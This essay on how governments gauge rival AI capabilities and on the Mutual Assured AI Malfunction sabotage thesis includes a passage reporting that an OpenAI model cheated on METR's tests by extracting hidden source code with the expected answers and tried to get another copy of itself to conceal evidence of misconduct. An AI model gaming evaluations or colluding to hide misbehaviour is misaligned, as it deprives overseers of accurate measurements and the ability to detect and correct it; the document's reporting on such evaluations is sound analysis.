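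Little of the important information was secret. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024. In late December it published V3, the model from which it developed R1, along with a technical paper describing how it had trained V3. A state that was surprised in January had overlooked public documents, so more spies would not have helped it much. US agencies failed differently in Iraq before 1991, when they missed a hidden programme.

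DeepSeek's paper put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure became the most famous number from the episode, and many readers mistook it for the cost of the whole effort. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Arnold's statement that R1 cost "considerably less" than American frontier models may be true of the training run, but the company's total costs are not public. The claim about compute has held up better. Epoch estimates that R1 used about a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4, and labels that estimate "confident".

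DeepSeek's R1 did not put China ahead. According to Epoch's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and OpenAI's o3, announced a month before R1, scores 147 to R1's 139. An analyst who judged DeepSeek by its compute would have underestimated its capability (a false negative), and an official who took the stock market panic as proof that China had overtaken the United States would have overestimated China's position (a false positive).

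### How far behind are Chinese models?

Since then, governments have tested Chinese models regularly. In an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a skill θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model solves the task is

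*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

CAISI estimates the models' skills by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It then rescales the skills so that a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving. The lag is the time since American models were at V4's level.

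The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, whose weights stay private. The table sets these estimates beside Epoch's and DeepSeek's own. CAISI matched GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to American models of similar ability, and the lags given for it are the gaps between its release date and theirs.

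| Model | Who measured it | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | Independent institute | General | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government | General | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | General | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK government | Cyberattack, short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US government | General | About 6 months |
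| GLM-5.2 | US government | Cyberattack | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK government | Cyberattack | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long ones |

DeepSeek and CAISI reached different figures for V4 mainly because they chose different tests. On one mathematics contest, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, both too close to the maximum for the test to show much difference between them. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has never published, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A model may also have memorised questions from a public test during training, which it can't have done with an unpublished one.

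CAISI has a stake in the outcome, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch's average of seven months for earlier Chinese models is also closer to CAISI's figure than to DeepSeek's. The British figure of five months for V4, which covers only cyberattack, is halfway between CAISI's and DeepSeek's.

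Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and described the two countries as near parity. This could be consistent with an eight-month lag, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. A politician could truthfully quote either figure, but the two would leave very different impressions.

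The estimates cover only models that companies have released. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, a delay as long as some of the lags in the table. An apparent lag of six months would really be ten if only American labs were holding back models four months ahead of their public ones, and two if only Chinese labs were. UK AISI adds that its result cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent American advances.

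### Measuring a model with the developer's help

Testers can get uncertain results even when a lab cooperates. In June 2026 the testing organisation METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's written reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

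METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
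| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The first figure makes Sol roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released four months earlier, while the last is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That inference is reasonable, but an inference based on a trend is likely to miss a sudden jump.

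OpenAI also had the legal right to block METR's conclusions that rested on private information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not alter its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Three months later, another OpenAI model received two very different scores for a simpler reason. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, and human testers could solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses features OpenAI designed for the model. The standard software lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, while OpenAI's features also preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 96.7% with these features even at the lowest reasoning setting.

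ARC Prize regards both scores as valid. The lower one is for comparing models under the same conditions, and the higher one shows what Astra can do with its maker's tools. News outlets compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored on the standard software, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did too. An intelligence agency that stole Astra's weights without the surrounding software could make the opposite mistake and underrate the model.

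Outsiders cannot easily test how much of a lab's research its own AI already does. This may be what a rival most wants to know, because AI that improves AI could speed up everything else. METR did not believe Sol could fully automate AI research, but this judgment rested partly on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI supplied.

### Arnold's four problems, a year later

Arnold argued in August 2025 that the United States and China could not monitor each other's AI work closely enough to make threats of sabotage safe. He named four problems, and evidence from 2026 supports some better than others.

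He thought governments would rely too much on compute, chips and data centres, and would miss advances in algorithms, model design and the efficient use of data. Epoch's figures support this for individual labs. Compute has been a better guide to whole countries, because the United States has more of it and has also produced every frontier model since 2023. Arnold suggests also tracking algorithms, model design and data use, but an unpublished algorithm is much harder to observe than a data centre.

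Arnold also feared that progress would come in bursts too fast for observers to follow, and there have been bursts. In April 2026, two models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% to 62.7% between Sol and Astra. But testers have also become quick. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment's overall estimate of K3's cyber ability rested on a single set of 41 tasks, so it was rough. It also came only after K3 had been built and released.

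The third problem is that AI development is spread over many labs and sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models. In China, the lead has moved quickly between companies. CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, and said the same of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model anywhere in June, and K3 beat it on cyber tests in July. An agency that had put all its effort into DeepSeek after the shock of 2025 would often have been watching the wrong company. However, Delaney notes that compute is still highly centralised.

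The last problem Arnold raises is that spying can itself cause a crisis, because the access that lets a state monitor a lab also lets it steal the lab's work. The United States partly avoids this risk because it can study China's open-weight models without breaking into anything. The leading American models are closed, so China can use the public versions, but to see the weights or an unreleased model it would have to steal them or recruit an insider.

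Arnold expected states to spread false information that made their AI look weaker than it was. The public record of 2026 shows companies doing the reverse, because they want customers and investors to think their products are strong. DeepSeek's figures made V4 look about six months more advanced than CAISI's evaluation did. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test. If a rival government took such claims at face value, they could make a lab look more dangerous than it was, as Saddam Hussein's ambiguity about his weapons did for Iraq.

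Delaney gives several reasons to think China can learn a good deal about American AI. China has capable spies, American labs probably lack the security to keep them out, and AI progress has been steady enough that an outsider who knows last year's trend can forecast this year's fairly well. He thinks even an explosive improvement would take months or years, which leaves time to notice it. Arnold agrees that security at American labs is lax. These arguments suggest that each country may know the other's current AI abilities to within several months, which would be good compared with the estimate on Iraq. But Delaney adds that China could have an accurate picture of American AI without knowing what the technology will lead to. He says many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will ever produce superintelligence, so they could misjudge the danger even if they had all the evidence.

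### What a lab intends

US analysts concluded that the reactor at al-Kibar was for weapons by ruling out other uses. That method fails with AI because AI models have obvious uses other than as weapons. Moonshot's K3 completed the whole simulated network attack once in ten attempts, but the skills it needed overlap heavily with those that programmers pay for and that defenders use to find weaknesses in their own systems. The result is strong evidence of what K3 can do, but almost no evidence of why Moonshot built it.

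According to AI Frontiers, all the major American labs say they want to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. The leading Chinese labs speak of the national goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. When Saddam called the French reactor a step towards an Arab atomic weapon, he spoke for the government that would own it, whereas the head of an American company who promises superintelligence speaks for a company with no army, often to potential investors.

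Delaney treats China as a fairly unified actor but notes that in the United States many private companies make the key decisions about AI. So there may be no American plan to discover, only the plans of several competitors. Washington could change this quickly by taking control of a lab, just as Iran's leaders could order a bomb in one meeting. Chinese companies have closer ties to their government, which can require their help at any time, so it is hard to tell a commercial project from a state one. Delaney expects that Washington would take a more active role if China attacked American AI projects, so an attack meant to stop a national project could help create one, as with Iraq after Osirak.

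Developers can also be wrong about their own systems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the low scores of its model Sol puzzled the company. When OpenAI used its own software, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more moves than people to learn a new game, but the model Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. A spy in a lab's boardroom would learn what the lab hopes to build, but perhaps not what its next model will be able to do, because the lab itself may not know.

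A model may also hide its own misconduct. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, but said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The CIA made a similar inference in the memorandum that took years of fruitless searches as a sign that Iraq's mobile laboratories were well hidden. In the invented example used for that case, the empty search made it less likely that any laboratories existed, but raised the chance of well-hidden ones from 25% to 29%. METR's worry is therefore sound as long as it concerns hidden misconduct in particular, and it has better grounds than the CIA's because Sol had already tried to hide something. METR thinks that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring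 would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a foreign intelligence agency would have to steal.

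## Preventive sabotage of AI projects: what evidence would justify it

A government may know a rival lab's current abilities to within several months, but it will know much less about what the lab can build next or what anyone will do with it. Under the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) thesis, governments would threaten sabotage, and might carry it out, based on such evidence.

### What the thesis claims

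Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state that builds a superintelligence could dominate every other state if it controls the system, or endanger everyone if it loses control. Either risk gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. If every state expects such sabotage, they argue, none will dare to race for dominance.

MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower attacked because the other could still have destroyed it in return. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM inverts this logic. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM is a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference and compare MAIM to the American attacks on Iran's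 nuclear programme. They describe the target as an "imminent" threat, but the sabotage would be preventive, because it would come before the rival had a superintelligence or a plan to attack with it.

The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. A small lead could then quickly become decisive. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they imagine Beijing overtaking the American labs and coming close to AI that improves itself. States would rely on espionage to detect such a project, and later also on inspections, which the threat of sabotage would help them demand.

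The thesis is partly a forecast and partly advice, and readers have had trouble separating the two. The paper's abstract claims MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, while an appendix denies that the authors advocate attacks. In the paper's summary, frightened states may threaten sabotage. In the version Hendrycks posted online as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, they "may preventively sabotage" their rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, writing that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation on their own, "disruption would clearly be warranted". A claim that sabotage is warranted needs evidence about the particular lab, unlike a forecast of how frightened governments will behave.

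MAIM is far from certain as a forecast. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by six months or more, and if that happens, a 60% chance that Washington will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These are one analyst's personal estimates. He also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has little hope of competing.

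### A line that nobody can see

A missile launch is an unmistakable sign of nuclear attack, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find no equivalent for AI. They expect "salami slicing", in which a lab advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. If AI did 30% of a lab's research and that share rose by five percentage points every quarter, it would reach 95% after 13 quarters, and no quarter would look much different from the one before. A rival that intended to act at 95% would have to explain why it tolerated 90%, and would have to measure the difference from abroad.

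*Refining MAIM* (2025) gives further reasons to doubt that anyone could measure how close an AI project is to a dangerous capability. The paper comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI. Training a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the lab intends that. A finished model can gain abilities when its developers give it better tools. A foreign government also has to rely on stolen, partial information about what the developers think, and the developers are often wrong about what their own next model will be able to do.

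Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney similarly argues that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that Russia is more careful than it would be if its jets faced no such risk.

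These examples show that a vague threat can frighten a rival, but they are less helpful to a state deciding whether to carry one out. If someone brought down the grid, everyone would know, and people could argue only about how severe the damage was. Outsiders may not know whether a recursion has started at all. As with Waxman's test, no court would define "reasonable." Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as empty as "artificial general intelligence" would be useless.

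### Late warning

MIRI's main objection to the recursion trigger is that it comes too late, because a government that waits until a lab's AI can do the lab's research is reacting at the last possible moment. Some critics think a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time.

How much time depends on the agencies as well as the AI. If a recursion takes twelve months, spies need four months to notice it, and leaders need three to check the evidence and decide, five months remain for action. If it takes six months, they decide a month too late. (These durations are invented, but agencies took nearly four years to learn that Iran had stopped its warhead work.)

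Delaney points out that the speed of AI progress makes this problem worse. If AI improves very fast, China will not see the danger in time. If it improves slowly, China will have the best evidence but the least reason to attack, because the United States may never get far enough ahead to be dangerous. Sabotage makes sense only at speeds in between.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a leading model, because both are easier to monitor than research. MIRI acknowledges that this would stop advanced AI from being developed at all and delay its benefits. A state that enforced this line by force would make fewer mistakes about whether a rival had crossed it, but more about whether crossing it mattered, because it would attack projects that were years from any danger and others that would never have become dangerous.

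### Delay as a result

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China routinely interfered with each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. MIRI admits that the sample is small, and players may not act as governments would.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, an earlier RAND essay by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, raised related doubts. Mazarr summarises two of them: neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and a state that finished its superintelligence first could prevent the attack altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja quote another, that the threat of sabotage may not deter. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well keep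 going.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it stops no one, because it makes the riskiest methods less attractive and forces a racing state to spend money on protection instead of research. They also argue that today's leading projects are easy to disrupt because they depend on enormous sites that nobody could quickly move or hide.

Delaying an AI project helps only if someone uses the extra time to reduce the danger. After the bombing of Iran in June 2025, Iran needed about six months longer to build a nuclear weapon, but the two sides did not use that time to reach a lasting agreement. Sabotage that only postpones the danger has a low chance of averting it, so the formula for the action threshold requires stronger evidence to justify it.

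### False alarms

Suppose an agency watches 1,000 suspect AI projects. All the figures here are invented, and 1,000 is far more projects than exist, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. In 5% of the projects, or 50, AI is close to doing the research by itself. The agency's alarm flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Near the line | Not near it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
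| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are true. The alarm classifies most projects correctly, but there are so many harmless projects that the tenth of them it flags outnumber the dangerous ones it catches. If 1% of projects were near the line, 7% of alarms would be true, and if 20% were, 67% would be. An alarm is therefore more likely to be true when more labs are near the line, and an agency that does not know how many are cannot tell how much to trust it.

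Even when an alarm is true, a project near the line may stall, or its owner may never use the result against anyone. If half of such projects would go on to do the feared harm, an alarm means a 15% chance of harm, which is the figure to compare with the action threshold.

The next table sets the feared loss at 100 units. It uses the Osirak section's version of the formula, which includes the chance that an attack turns a harmless project into a dangerous one.

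| Action | Harm it does | Chance it works | Chance it provokes a harmless project | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 5 | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Covert sabotage that may provoke | 5 | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Open attack | 20 | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Covert sabotage that usually only delays | 5 | 10% | 0% | 50% |

A 15% chance of harm justifies covert sabotage only if the sabotage works half the time and provokes nobody. A leader who mistook the 30% for the chance of harm would also approve sabotage that may provoke a response. Delaney expects Washington to take a more active role after a Chinese attack, which is a reason to take the risk of provocation seriously.

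A second alarm should help most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it also has the same error rates, 77% of the projects flagged by both are near the line. But the same cause may trigger both alarms, such as a new commercial cloud service that buys chips and uses a lot of power. If the second alarm wrongly flags half of the harmless projects that the first one flagged, only 40% of the projects flagged by both are near the line. In 2002, three other sources who seemed to confirm Curveball's story similarly raised analysts' confidence, by more than they should have.

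Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that responds to pressure by protecting its AI sites and refusing to negotiate will have given "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. This is too strong, because labs have reasons to protect their sites from thieves and vandals, and a government that has just been threatened has an obvious reason to protect them from attack. If 95% of the dangerous projects in the example and 70% of the harmless ones would protect themselves, seeing a project do so raises the probability that it is dangerous from 30% to only 37%.

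RAND researchers recommend such protection as a way to keep the peace. Mazarr would disperse and defend AI sites so that nobody could expect to gain from attacking them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. A government that followed this advice would look belligerent by Hendrycks and Khoja's test.

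### When the stakes seem unlimited

Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as a threat to their "continued existence". A loss that large pushes the action threshold towards zero, as human extinction does in the section on the one percent doctrine.

But an attack on a nuclear power could also end in disaster. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even sabotage without explosions carries some risk of nuclear war. Let *w* be the chance that sabotage leads to such a war, and *W* the loss if it does. Ignoring smaller harms, the cost of the attack is *w* × *W*, and the threshold is

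*p\** = (*w* × *W*) / (*e* × *L*)

where *e* is the chance that the sabotage works and *L* the loss from the rival's superintelligence. If a leader thinks nuclear war and domination by a rival are equally disastrous, *W* and *L* are equal and cancel. The threshold is then *w*/*e*, however enormous the stakes. With a 2% chance of war and sabotage that works half the time, it is 4%. With a 10% chance of war and sabotage that works one time in five, it is 50%.

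Some people would not accept that the two losses are equal. If they believe an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone and a nuclear war would not, *L* is larger and the threshold is lower. According to Delaney, the comparison depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to learn to control superintelligence, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that the United States dominated. People who disagree about these will set different thresholds even if they agree on all the facts about the lab.

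The size of *L* is also a forecast. Delaney notes that a state with a decisive advantage might still decide against crushing its rival, because doing so could divert resources from its own growth and would put its cities at risk if a few of the rival's nuclear weapons survived. Predicting that a rival will be able to dominate a state is therefore different from predicting that it will do so, and only the second prediction puts the state's existence at stake.

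Both rivals can use the same reasoning. Jason Arnold describes in AI Frontiers how each side might conclude that it has to strike first because it expects the other to. The risk from false alarms also grows over time. If each government has an independent 10% chance each year of a false alarm about the other and always acts on it, the chance of at least one needless attack within five years is 65%.

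Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think a weak competitor such as Russia might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models. To reduce the danger, they propose talks that clarify what each side will not accept and an agreed ladder of responses that starts with mild ones. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but a doctrine that calls sabotage self-defence makes it easier for officials to act on weak evidence, and Luban's objection to a general licence for preventive war applies to it.

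The earlier RAND essay warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His proposal assumes that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side complete superiority. The sudden jumps in cyber ability in 2026 cast some doubt on that assumption, though a jump on a test does not amount to military supremacy. Mazarr accepts that a single sharp threshold would change the situation.

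### Who would have to prove what

Under the traditional law of self-defence, the state that uses force has to justify it. Hendrycks and Khoja in effect reverse this by arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a response to it. But the evidence still has to show that a project is such a bid. Wildeford and Delaney note that the world now treats training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments understand the stakes, and compare it to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. If they are right, more governments may accept sabotage in principle, but it will be no easier to tell whether a particular project is a bid for dominance.

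Iraq had to account for its weapons because the Security Council imposed that duty after the Gulf War. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a duty to show that its AI projects are harmless, so a rival cannot fairly treat silence about them as a breach. Until they accept one, a state that sabotages another's project bears the whole burden of proof, and its evidence will usually be poor.

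MIRI argues that the proposal to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. The threat requires a red line that the threatening state can monitor, and the state would need inspections to monitor it. Hendrycks and Khoja see the process as gradual, with states relying on espionage at first and moving to inspections as both sides come to prefer them to guessing. That may happen, but the early years, when the evidence is worst, would be the most dangerous.

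Two states could share the burden of proof by agreeing on how to handle an alarm. The accuser would first have to produce enough evidence to call for an answer, and the suspect would then have to give one. For the 135 alarms in the example, suppose that inspectors could clear 80% of the harmless projects but would also wrongly clear 10% of the dangerous ones.

| After the alarm | Near the line | Not near it | Share near the line |
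|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 4 | 76 | 5% |
| Not cleared | 36 | 19 | 65% |

The inspectors' findings either reduce a 30% suspicion to a small worry or raise it to a serious case. Inspections are less informative if innocent labs refuse to answer. If half of the harmless projects stayed uncleared because their owners feared theft of their methods, the probability that an uncleared project is dangerous would be 43%.

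### Declared limits, inspectors and talks

Inspectors need something definite to check. A lab cannot prove that it is not secretly running recursive self-improvement somewhere, but a country could account for its chips, much as South Africa accounted for its uranium. If states had agreed to limit how many chips one project may use, an accuser would only have to show that a site had exceeded the limit, not forecast what the project would become.

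Hendrycks and Khoja mention methods for verifying where chips are and for inspecting data centres with the help of AI, work they called early but promising in 2025. Inspectors would have to account for chips very thoroughly. Suppose a country declares a million chips and inspectors can account for 95%. With the round figures used earlier for chips, the missing 50,000 could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in under three days, and that of the much larger Grok 3 in less than seven months. Inspectors could therefore miss a serious project, especially if its developers had found efficient methods.

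Outside evaluators working inside the labs could see what a chip count leaves out, including how much of the research the AI does by itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for such evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to admitting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Both companies are American, and they made these promises voluntarily, not to Beijing. An official in Beijing would also have to trust the evaluators, hear what they found, and believe that no secret government project existed elsewhere. American officials would have the same worries about Chinese labs. The arrangement could help in a dispute between the two countries if both chose the evaluators, who then reported only agreed facts, such as whether a recursion was under way.

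On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to that term. The Chinese statement a day later used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's choice of words. The next exchange was due by November. Either government could use the channel or the dialogue to ask about an alarm before acting on it, though neither is an inspection agreement.
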